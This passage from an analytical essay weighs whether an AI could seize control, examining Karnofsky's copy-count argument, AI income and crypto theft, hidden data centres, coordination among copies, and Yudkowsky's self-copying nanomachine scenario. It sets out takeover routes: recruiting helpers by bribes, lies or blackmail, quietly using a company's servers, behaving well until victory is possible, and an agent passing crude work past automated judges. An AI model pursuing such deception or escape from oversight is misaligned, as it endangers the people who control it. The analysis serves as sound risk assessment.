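On the opposite reading, the newcomers won only because they had bodies, weapons, reinforcements and willing allies. Cortés's men could hold a king at swordpoint, and they had steel and horses, which nobody in Mexico could make or could take from them at a distance. An AI on a server would have none of these things, and its human allies would have to supply them. The conquests therefore support the claim that an able newcomer with some resources can gain more, but they give little support to the claim that intelligence is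 enough from almost any starting position.

### The expeditions that failed

People remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won. Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region in one generation can hardly be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He also says that he predicted a third case before he found Afonso. But he was looking for another success, which can't show how often such attempts fail. Asked at his talk about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar.

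Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains in Mexico, sailed from Guatemala in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. His expedition failed even though he had Spanish weapons, long experience of conquest and a large contingent of indigenous people whom he had forced to come. His men plundered the local population, and many members of the expedition died in the snow while crossing the Andes. On the other side, Alvarado found that a rival Spaniard, Diego de Almagro, had arrived first. He negotiated and went back to Guatemala. Dyck notes that most histories of the conquest of Peru mention the episode only in passing.

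Sebastián de Belalcázar, who marched on Quito at around the same time, had thousands of Cañari warriors with him. According to testimony that Bravo Guerreira collected, Cañari leaders had asked for Spanish help against their enemies and offered to guide the troops. The two expeditions took different routes, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the Spaniards' skill and steel weapons were much less effective without local people willing to help them.

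Kokotajlo's stated conclusion is that a small force can "occasionally" conquer a large region, and one success is enough to establish that, despite the failures. The failures matter more for the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would *probably* succeed, because estimating a probability requires counting them too. If two expeditions in the Americas brought down empires and six to twelve failed, the success rate was between 14% and 25%, though most of the failed expeditions never met an empire to conquer. A rate that low would still be alarming if many AIs could make the attempt.

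## Karnofsky's argument from the number of AI workers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that AIs could defeat humanity by sheer numbers, unlike the Spaniards who conquered Mexico and Peru, who were few and relied on local allies. In his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines AIs that are no smarter than people. Each can do what a skilled remote worker can do, but so many run at once that together they rival human civilisation in population and resources.

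Karnofsky means a literal defeat, in which the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that the AIs want this and coordinate with each other, and leaves the reasons to later essays. He also recounts Bostrom's argument about superpowers, but thinks the danger does not depend on it.

Karnofsky's argument relies on computing power instead of superior intelligence. If it is correct, AI could be dangerous well before anyone builds a superintelligence. But people own the computers, so the argument also depends on what those owners let the AIs use.

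### How many copies could run

A copy is one running instance of an AI model. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that has just finished training has enough hardware for a great many copies. The number that it could run for a year is:

copies = training compute ÷ (compute per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky based his inputs on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need. He assumed 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations per second to run each copy. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the same computing could run 317 million copies for a year, and his figure of about 300 million is right. That is about 6% of the working-age population, which he takes to be roughly five billion, and is within his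 stated range of 5% to 10%.

The figure may understate the labour available. A copy that runs all year works nearly 8,800 hours, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee. If each copy thinks at human speed, 317 million copies would do the work of about 1.4 billion people. The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long training took. If the developer trained the model in three months, the same machines could run nearly 1.3 billion copies.

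The inputs are much less certain than the division. Karnofsky notes that 10^14 is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate of the running cost, and that 10^30 is about ten times her central estimate of the training compute available in 2036. Changing them makes a large difference:

| Training compute (operations) | Compute per copy (operations per second) | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
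| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^29 | 10^15 | 3 million |
| 10^27 | 10^14 | 317,000 |

Karnofsky says that Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher total than his, but for an AI that arrives later. Conversely, if human-level AI needs less training than he assumed, it will arrive sooner, and its developer will have fewer machines to run it on.

### The inputs in 2026 and the "country of geniuses"

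AI companies rarely publish how much computing they use to train their best models. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 a little below 10^27 operations, about a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. The last row of the table is therefore closer to recent conditions than the first. It is also close to an estimate by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about AI. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page accompanying their 2025 book, they estimate that around 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running in August 2025. The match is partly luck, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing an instance needs, and GPT-5 could not do everything a remote worker can.

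Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects much larger numbers soon. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Each copy can use the internet, give people instructions and work alone for weeks, and it absorbs information and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei writes that the computers used to train the model could run this many copies, which matches the cluster sizes he expects by about 2027. A million copies at those speeds would do the work of 10 million to 100 million people, so Amodei's version can approach Karnofsky's total with far fewer copies.

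Amodei then asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million such people appear somewhere in the world. Fortune (2026) quotes him as answering that the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He grants that the analogy is imperfect, because the motives of AIs could range from complete obedience to something quite alien. He also grants that the physical world may respond too slowly for AIs to use their full speed.

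Amodei's "country" also differs from a real one in an important way. A real country has territory, power stations and usually an army, while Amodei's would occupy a company's buildings and run on electricity that somebody else generates. If his 50 million people appeared with no land or food, and a landlord could put them all to sleep, the adviser would still be worried but would start by contacting the landlord.

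### From copies to a base that people cannot shut down

Karnofsky acknowledges that people could unplug the AIs, and most of his essay's appendix is about how the AIs might prevent this. They would start on a company's servers, doing useful work and making money for the company through trading strategies, software and inventions. With money, they could rent or buy more hardware and run more copies. They could also research how to run more copies on the same hardware, and the added copies could help create still more.

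The AIs would then need human allies, whom they could recruit with payments, lies, blackmail, or an honest promise to treat them better once the AIs are in charge. These allies would sign the leases and rent the servers. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might not notice anything unusual. Alternatively, the AIs could find security holes in their own company's systems and use its servers for themselves while appearing to work for the company.

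The AIs would do all this to set up an "AI headquarters", where they could run servers and factories without risk of being shut down. Karnofsky expects people to hesitate to attack it once it has enough weapons and allies, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. From there the AIs could develop weapons, break into computers around the world and build robots, until the AIs that people still relied on joined in.

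Karnofsky considers two starting points. In the one he thinks more likely, people create huge numbers of AIs for profit and give them work throughout the economy, perhaps including work with military equipment. The AIs behave well until they have a real chance of winning. This scenario would support only the weaker claim that intelligence is enough when combined with resources people have already given the AIs.

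In the other scenario, people run only a few human-level AIs, but the world is full of computers that could run more. Karnofsky borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some helpers and start earning money. From outside, the operation might look like a small trading firm that rents a lot of machines. This scenario comes much closer to the claim that an AI could take over from almost any starting position, and it depends heavily on the AI getting money.

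### Earning the money

The Remote Labor Index gives some evidence on whether AIs could earn money by honest work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in all. AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps, attempt work such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

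The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the scores of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AI workers Karnofsky describes can do anything a remote employee can. They do not exist yet, but they look much closer than they did a year earlier.

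An agent can score well on the index and still lose money. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. In the July tests, the Center allowed up to $150 of computing per project for the leading model. With a success rate of 15.8%, an agent paid only for acceptable work would earn an average of $32 on a $200 project, and would lose money if it spent a quarter of that budget. At 41.3%, it would earn $83. Larger projects raise the average value to about $580, and an agent that succeeded equally often on those would earn about $240 per attempt. On these figures, AI agents went from probably losing money as freelancers to possibly earning a living within four months.

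An AI might earn more by working dishonestly. One floor-plan project in the July tests also required a picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. An automated judge tested by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.3%. An AI could therefore get paid for a lot of bad work by customers who rely on other AIs to check it.

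Competition is a more serious limit on profits. Anyone can rent the leading models, so the price of a service should fall towards the cost of the computing as more agents offer it. A misaligned AI would make large profits only by doing something that publicly available systems could not, such as trading better or inventing something valuable. Karnofsky mentions both possibilities, but the index does not measure an AI's ability to do either.

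Running more copies would also be expensive. Anthropic charges $40 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that Fable 5.2 writes. A copy that wrote 50 tokens a second for a year would cost about $63,000, not counting the charge for what it read, and a million copies would cost about $63 billion. An AI that ran its own software on rented chips would pay less, but it would still need a very large income to grow from a few copies to millions.

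### Stealing the money

Theft is a faster way to get money. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the thieves moved the money to a new wallet (an account for cryptocurrency) every 25 seconds and made about 40,000 transactions within days. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, thought the thieves were more likely to have used ordinary automation with human oversight than an AI agent. The theft is still useful evidence about AI takeover, because it shows what happens to a very large sum once its owner and the police are looking for it.

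The US Secret Service said that it and the industry identified and froze a significant part of the money within minutes. Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that US authorities had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion by 12 November.

How much a thief kept depended on the type of coin. Some coins have a central issuer that can block transfers. Tether, one such issuer, froze stolen coins 37 minutes after they arrived, and Circle, another, blocked $823 million, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Nobody can block bitcoin or ether like this. By Elliptic's figures of 20 November, the theft totaled $6.43 billion, of which $2.85 billion was frozen or seized and $2.35 billion was still in wallets that investigators had linked to the attack. The other $1.2 billion or so was in neither group. Elliptic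 saw few signs that the thieves had turned their coins into usable cash.

Even $1.2 billion would pay for about 19,000 copies for a year at Anthropic's prices, but a thief probably couldn't spend all of it. A researcher who tracks North Korean hackers told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and the launderers then bear the risk that the money will be frozen. An AI would need similar partners, who would take a large cut and might cheat the AI or report it.

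An AI could use stolen money to pay for freelancers, small servers and bribes, because the sums are small and many sellers ask few questions. A data centre would be much harder to buy. The most advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers, a large order needs a delivery address, and a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs a contract with a power company. Investigators can watch all of these. Stolen money could therefore help an AI to survive and recruit people, but it is poorly suited to building the industrial base that Karnofsky describes.

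A careful AI might commit many small thefts rather than one that attracts wide attention. The FBI blamed North Korea for a separate scheme that used hijacked messaging apps and deepfake videos to steal $400 million over 18 months. The blockchain firm Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion in losses since 2021 to suspected North Korean hackers. US officials say this money helps pay for the country's weapons. But even with territory, an army and a government that protects its hackers, North Korea is still far from dominating the world.

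### The people who own the data centres

The most obvious objection to the argument from numbers is that the copies run in data centres that people own. Karnofsky concedes that if everyone realised what the AIs were doing, people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. He replies that the AIs could hide a huge population of copies in a fairly small space, perhaps underground, or spread it over many sites.

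Karnofsky's own inputs make a hidden headquarters hard to believe for hundreds of millions of copies. Suppose that a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and draws one kilowatt, including its cooling. Each chip could then run ten copies, so 317 million copies would need about 32 million chips and 32 gigawatts, which is roughly Britain's average demand for electricity and too much to hide underground. Ten thousand copies would need only a thousand chips and one megawatt, which would attract no attention. An AI could therefore run thousands of copies in secret, but it would have to run hundreds of millions in the open unless it learned to run them on far less power. If it cut the power per copy a thousandfold, all 317 million would need 32 megawatts, and the hidden headquarters would become plausible again.

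Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI doesn't need its own civilisation at the start. It can use our computers, industrial machines and laboratories, and have existing robots build better robot factories, until it no longer needs us. They also put little weight on comparing the number of AI copies with the number of people, because they expect one AI to be far more capable than any human. Their reply is a good answer to the claim that an AI must build a chip industry before it can be dangerous. It is less convincing about the period before the AI is self-sufficient, when it could use human infrastructure only as long as the owners didn't notice or didn't want to stop it.

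A company might not want to switch off its AIs if they wrote most of its software and earned most of its income, because doing so could ruin it. Binance did close its exchange for several days after the theft, so companies will sometimes halt a profitable system when the damage is obvious. Karnofsky expects the evidence about an AI headquarters to be more ambiguous, with signs that the AIs there want autonomy and behave unethically but no clear view of the full threat. The owners would then have to accept a sure loss to avoid a danger they were unsure about, while their competitors might keep their own AIs running.

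### What more workers cannot speed up

Karnofsky's argument also assumes that a large population of AIs could quickly turn its labour into new technology. The history of science gives some reason to doubt this. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but neither scientific nor economic progress has obviously sped up to match. Large engineering projects also take a long time even with plenty of skilled staff. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale.

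Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computing, shows how little extra workers may help. If a fraction s of a project has to wait for something that more workers cannot speed up, N workers can finish the project at most 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one. When a tenth of the work has to wait, 300 million workers are at most about 10 times as fast as one worker, and a thousand workers could already be 9.9 times as fast. The part that has to wait is a bottleneck, the slowest necessary input, which limits the whole project however fast the rest goes.

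However, the number of articles is a poor measure of progress, because much of the growth may be in papers that add little. Every copy of a model, by contrast, could be as good as the best one. Copies could also take over tasks that slow down human projects, such as writing software, checking designs and negotiating with suppliers. Adding copies would then shrink s as well as increase N. And an AI that wanted to take over might not need a fighter aircraft or anything else that takes fifteen years. Amdahl's law makes it unlikely that 300 million copies would be 300 million times as productive as one, but Karnofsky's argument requires only that they outproduce their human opponents.

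### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky's comparison with a working population makes sense only if the copies work for a common cause. Copies of the same model share the same training, so they probably have similar tendencies. But each works for a different user with different instructions, and different companies' models may have quite different goals. In 2022, Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would cooperate, and suggested only that they could communicate by means as simple as email.

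Large numbers also make secrecy harder. Suppose each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the plan in a given year. A million copies would keep the secret for a year with a probability of about 37%, but for ten million the probability would be only about 1 in 22,000. The AIs could reduce this risk by telling only a few copies about the plan, or by making no plan and waiting until all of them saw the same opportunity. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people who have put up with a government for years turn on it within days once they see that they could win. He expects some AIs to be caught misbehaving before then, but doubts that this would persuade the world to stop using AI.

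Another objection is that if many companies and governments have capable AIs, a group of AIs that turned against people would face all the others. Karnofsky replied in 2022 that this balance of power doesn't help if AIs in general have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against us, because the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs compared with that of people. Much therefore depends on how widespread misalignment is. If nearly all AIs are misaligned, the defenders' own systems may join the attack or stand aside. If only one company's AIs are misaligned, numbers would favor people, because most of the copies would be on the human side.

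By July 2025, when he had joined Anthropic, Karnofsky was giving more weight to the difficulty of coordination between AIs, for instance those of different companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that this would account for many of the obstacles to a takeover. He still thought that people would be in great trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. But he also thought things could go well despite poor preparation, because the side with 90% of the resources has usually won in the past, and several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. If people remained reckless, he put the odds of a good outcome at about 50%.

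He had also come to think that the best strategy for a misaligned AI might be to make no move against humans and simply be helpful, honest and harmless. People would put it in charge of more and more until it wrote everyone's code and nobody could do without it. The AI would not have to steal money, recruit accomplices or hide a headquarters. Researchers who were suspicious of it would have little evidence, because it would never have misbehaved.

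The strategy of waiting does not account for developers replacing their models every few months, possibly with models that have different aims. An AI that does nothing for five years must either rely on its successors to share its aims or influence how people train them, which is risky because someone might notice. Karnofsky concludes that if people can make takeover very hard while AIs are still at about human level, they can use those AIs' work to prepare for more capable ones.

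## Molecular machines and the need for experiments

In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs need data centres, money and human helpers for a long time before they can do without people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has long argued that a superintelligence could skip most of this. It would design microscopic machines that copy themselves and have a laboratory make the first parts, which would give it industrial capacity without building factories. This is the strongest form of the claim that intelligence is enough to seize control from almost any starting position. Whether it holds depends on how far calculation can replace experiment.

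### Yudkowsky's scenario

Yudkowsky set out the scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He claims that a powerful enough mind with "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" would easily become independent of human infrastructure. In his example, an AI with internet access orders custom-made molecules from commercial laboratories. It then bribes or persuades someone, who doesn't know it is an AI, to combine them. The molecules form a tiny factory, which builds tougher and more versatile machines. These run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements in the air, and spread around the world unnoticed until they kill everyone at the same moment.

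The machines' ability to copy themselves would free the AI from human industry. Drexler, whose work Yudkowsky draws on, calculated that such machines could double in number every hour. A machine a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs roughly 10^-15 kilograms. After 80 doublings, or a little over three days, its descendants would weigh about a million tonnes if energy and raw materials kept up. Robot factories of ordinary size would take far longer to double in number.

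Yudkowsky calls his scenario a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence to think of something better. But the scenario is a lower bound only if it would work. If it wouldn't, the belief that a better plan exists needs other support.

### Drexler, Smalley and the chemistry of assemblers

Eric Drexler first proposed in 1981 that machines could build complex structures by holding reactive molecules in the right positions, a process now called mechanosynthesis. Ordinary chemistry, by contrast, mixes molecules and relies on random collisions. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined "molecular assemblers" that could build almost anything, including more assemblers, and in *Nanosystems* (1992) he worked out the engineering in detail.

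The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought assemblers were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the letters in which he and Drexler argued about it. Smalley originally objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler answered that enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in living cells, do precise chemistry without such fingers.

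Smalley then argued that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and therefore can't make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. A dry assembler might make them, he said, but it would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had found. Drexler replied that if a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer can choose other conditions or build something else. Smalley expected very few reactions to work reliably. Neither man could settle by argument how many would, and GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* later found still no consensus on whether the technology was feasible.

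Drexler's plans were also more gradual than Yudkowsky's scenario. In 2003 he described desktop factories with conveyors and computers, and ruled out swarms of roaming machines. He expected the factories to come from a long engineering effort in which each generation of molecular tools helped build the next. Yudkowsky's AI has to complete a similar sequence quickly and with few failures that anyone notices.

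### Why nobody can simulate a large molecule exactly

An AI could avoid most failures if it could calculate in advance how its machines would behave. The Schrödinger equation describes the electrons in ordinary matter very accurately, and electrons determine nearly all of chemistry, but the equation is hard to solve. Electrons repel one another, so a physicist can't calculate the behavior of each one separately. An exact solution has to assign a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons.

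Each electron has three coordinates. If a computer divides every coordinate into K points, then N electrons have K^(3N) possible arrangements, and the computer must store a number for each. With ten points per coordinate, every additional electron multiplies the memory needed by 1,000. The single electron of a hydrogen atom requires 1,000 numbers, the two electrons of helium require a million, and the ten electrons of a water molecule require 10^30. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and requires 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists have more efficient methods than a plain grid, and symmetries greatly reduce these totals, but the computation required by known exact methods still grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

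Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, keeps track only of how densely electrons fill each point in space, which takes three coordinates however many electrons there are. In return, the physicist has to guess at part of the effect that electrons have on one another. The simplest version, called LDA, treats the electrons around each point as a uniform cloud, and its cost grows roughly as N^3. A more accurate method, called GW, grows roughly as N^4. Suppose that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons and that the two methods differ only in these exponents:

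| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, has about 10,000 atoms, most of which have several electrons. A ribosome has more than 100,000 atoms. Researchers usually simulate molecules of this size with classical models that treat chemical bonds like springs. These models are fast, but the standard ones can't describe bonds breaking and forming, and an assembler's tools would have to make and break bonds.

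The approximations also lose accuracy. One test is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which determines, for example, the colour of an LED. LDA often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. Even a full GW calculation was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. In chemistry, a small error in energy can be serious, because the rate of a reaction is roughly proportional to e^(-E/kT), where E is the energy barrier and kT is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. An error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted rate about fiftyfold.

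The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who does calculations of this kind, objects that errors would accumulate in Yudkowsky's scenario. The AI would have to design the second machine using an uncertain model of the first, and so on, until the machines had to work everywhere on Earth. titotal put the chance that at least one step could not be solved by calculation at more than 99%. That figure is a personal guess, and it applies to a plan with almost no experiments, not to AI takeover in general.

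### The attempt to build with diamond

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) traced what became of an attempt to carry out Drexler's programme. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led this "nanofactory collaboration" from the early 2000s, and its researchers hoped to sell working nanofactories by 2030. They chose to build with diamond and similar carbon structures because these are very stiff.

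One of their papers simulated the most basic step, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and withdraws. A tool this small can't grip its load, so it has to bond to it, bond the load to the surface, and then break the first bond without breaking the second. According to the calculation, it took less energy to pull the carbon off again than to leave it behind. A tool with a germanium tip failed in four of five simulations, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. In a later paper that used a more advanced simulation, the germanium tool always succeeded, but titotal doubts that result.

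An experiment could have shown which simulation was right, but the collaboration had only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months of work on diamond, the team had a few blurred images of the surface. When the tip of the microscope lost its shape, the team had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. The team switched to silicon, where it flipped a tiny mechanical switch. titotal found hardly any work on the diamond project after 2013, and guessed in 2023 that nanofactories of Drexler's type were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that the technology would arrive by 2010.

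A small and poorly funded project is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, but better evidence about the kind of obstacle that stops such work. The theorists had spent years working out the best shape for a tool, but the experiment failed because nobody could see the surface clearly. A more intelligent planner might have foreseen this problem from published accounts of diamond microscopy, but it would still have needed a better microscope.

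Kokotajlo raised a different objection in the discussion under titotal's post, asking whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years. He guessed there was about a 50% chance of something very powerful of this kind, but only a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. titotal thought there was a more than 95% chance that self-copying machines more impressive than bacteria are possible in some material, but expected experiments to be the bottleneck, because human technicians work at human speed and people would have to build an automated laboratory before an AI could do without them.

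Kokotajlo replied that he was not assuming secrecy, and that superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants" could build such a laboratory in a year or two. He may well be right, but an AI that already had an obedient nation would be a long way towards taking over. His defence makes the machines more plausible by dropping Yudkowsky's assumption that the AI starts with little more than an internet connection.

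### Living cells and learned models

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer to anyone who thinks molecular machines are impossible. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page that accompanies their 2025 book, they point out that algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Ribosomes inside the algae follow coded instructions to build a vast range of proteins. Proteins can also make non-protein materials, such as bone and wood, which weakens one half of Smalley's dilemma.

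They also argue that a designer should be able to improve on biology, because evolution can only make small changes that are each useful at the time. The giraffe, for example, has a nerve some fifteen feet long that runs down the neck and back up to connect two places near the head. They add that weak forces hold folded proteins together, whereas diamond has strong bonds throughout. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* weakens this comparison by noting that strength has several meanings, and that a large diamond crystal resists impact less well than some materials made of protein.

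Algae prove that self-copying machines can exist, but they don't show that anyone could design one without experiments. Evolution reached the ribosome through an immense number of trials over a very long time, without any calculation. Calculation has been better at finding limits than at finding ways to reach them. In 1998 Freitas calculated that an artificial red blood cell made of diamond or corundum could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real one of the same volume, but nobody knows how to make such a cell.

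The other answer is that an AI doesn't need exact simulation. AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many proteins with high accuracy without solving the Schrödinger equation. It learned from proteins whose shapes people already knew. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without planet-sized computers, and says he hears this less often now. An engineer who needs only one working machine can also avoid hard cases by choosing parts that behave predictably, much as armies get by without solving their supply problems perfectly.

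These points refute the argument that molecular design is impossible because exact simulation is impossible. Experiments are still needed, though, because AlphaFold's training data came from decades of laboratory work on natural proteins, and no comparable data exist for machines that nobody has built. Predicting the shape of a protein is also easier than predicting how thousands of new parts will push, stick and react when they work together.

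### How much testing would remain

Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence could learn much more than people do from the same data. In *AGI Ruin* he notes that each bit of new information can eliminate up to half of the remaining possibilities. Forty well-chosen yes-or-no answers could therefore pick out one design from a trillion. This limit allows an AI to learn from very little data, but the AI could approach it only if its observations were relevant and it could predict what it would observe for each design. Making those predictions again requires computationally demanding simulation.

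In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but they list ways an AI could wait less. It could find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a fast one, run many tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. Engineers already do something like this with space probes, which they can't repair after launch.

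They also cite Einstein, whose general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before the eclipse observations of 1919 confirmed the theory. Relativity is close to the best case for pure thought, because a few simple laws govern the motion of planets and astronomers had measured that motion for centuries. The space probe is a fairer comparison, but its engineers test the parts thoroughly on the ground and use materials that industry has studied for generations.

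The number of experiments that have to happen in sequence matters more than the total. If a project needs 50 rounds and each takes two weeks to order, run and measure, it will last nearly two years, however fast the AI thinks between rounds. If better planning cuts this to five rounds, it will last ten weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the testing phase wouldn't have to be "all that long", but neither they nor titotal estimate the number of rounds.

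More rounds of testing would also give people more chances to notice. An AI might disguise its tests as ordinary research, but *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that most of what it needed to learn would be specific to molecular machines, so unrelated experiments wouldn't teach it. The disguise would be easier if many legitimate laboratories were working on similar machines. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think their case depends on any of this, and the takeover story in their book does not rely on such machines.

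### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist, offered a more general account in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to production when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei suggests asking the same about extra intelligence, and lists five things that can limit what it adds:

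- **The speed of the outside world.** Experiments on cells can take weeks and those on animals months, and many depend on the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help much until someone builds a bigger accelerator.
- **Complexity and chaos.** In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by only about ten days.
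- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and institutions slow down even technologies that work well.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation requires a minimum amount of energy for each bit that it erases.

Amodei thinks most of these limits loosen with time, because a powerful AI can find ways around them. It might design the accelerator, or replace an animal experiment with a quicker test on cells. He expects such an AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, and is even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time. But he very much doubts that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one, since too many experiments and pieces of equipment would have to work the first time.

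Amodei's list describes an AI that obeys the law. A misaligned AI could ignore many of the human constraints, although it would then have to hide what it was doing. The other four limits would apply to it as much as to anyone else. His forecast therefore offers little reassurance over a decade, but it counts against a version of Yudkowsky's scenario that takes only weeks.

### Theorems and drug trials

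By late 2026, AI had achieved far more in mathematics than in medicine. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes this proof and also reports OpenAI's proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. Meanwhile rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, had only just entered Phase 3, the large trials that normally come before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, according to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026).

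A proof contains everything needed to check it. An AI can try thousands of approaches, and a program such as Lean, which checks proofs line by line, can reject the bad ones without any contact with the outside world. Whether rentosertib helps patients depends on facts that nobody has observed yet, and observing them means following the disease for months. The proofs show that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could work out how an untested machine would behave, because it has no equivalent of Lean to catch its mistakes.

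The drug trial probably exaggerates the delay that a misaligned AI would face. Much of the time goes on protecting patients and satisfying regulators, which such an AI might not care about. Amodei also points out that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so doctors need large numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which worked very well, in nine months. It would be easier to tell whether a machine copies itself than whether a drug adds a few months of life.

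In another respect, the trial makes the AI's task look too easy. Chemists already knew how to manufacture rentosertib, and doctors knew how to measure its effects. Yudkowsky's AI would have to invent the machines, the tools to make them and perhaps the instruments to find out why the machines failed. Neither theorems nor drug trials measure how well an AI can invent these things. A better test would be whether AI systems can design new kinds of molecular machine that work the first time a laboratory builds them, and how quickly the number of failed attempts falls as the systems improve.

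## The hidden plan in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a slower takeover story in which molecular machines appear only near the end. For about three years before that, the AI depends on computers, laboratories and workers that people still largely control. It has to hide its plan from those people, or make sure that nobody who notices part of the plan stops the rest.

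### The story of Sable

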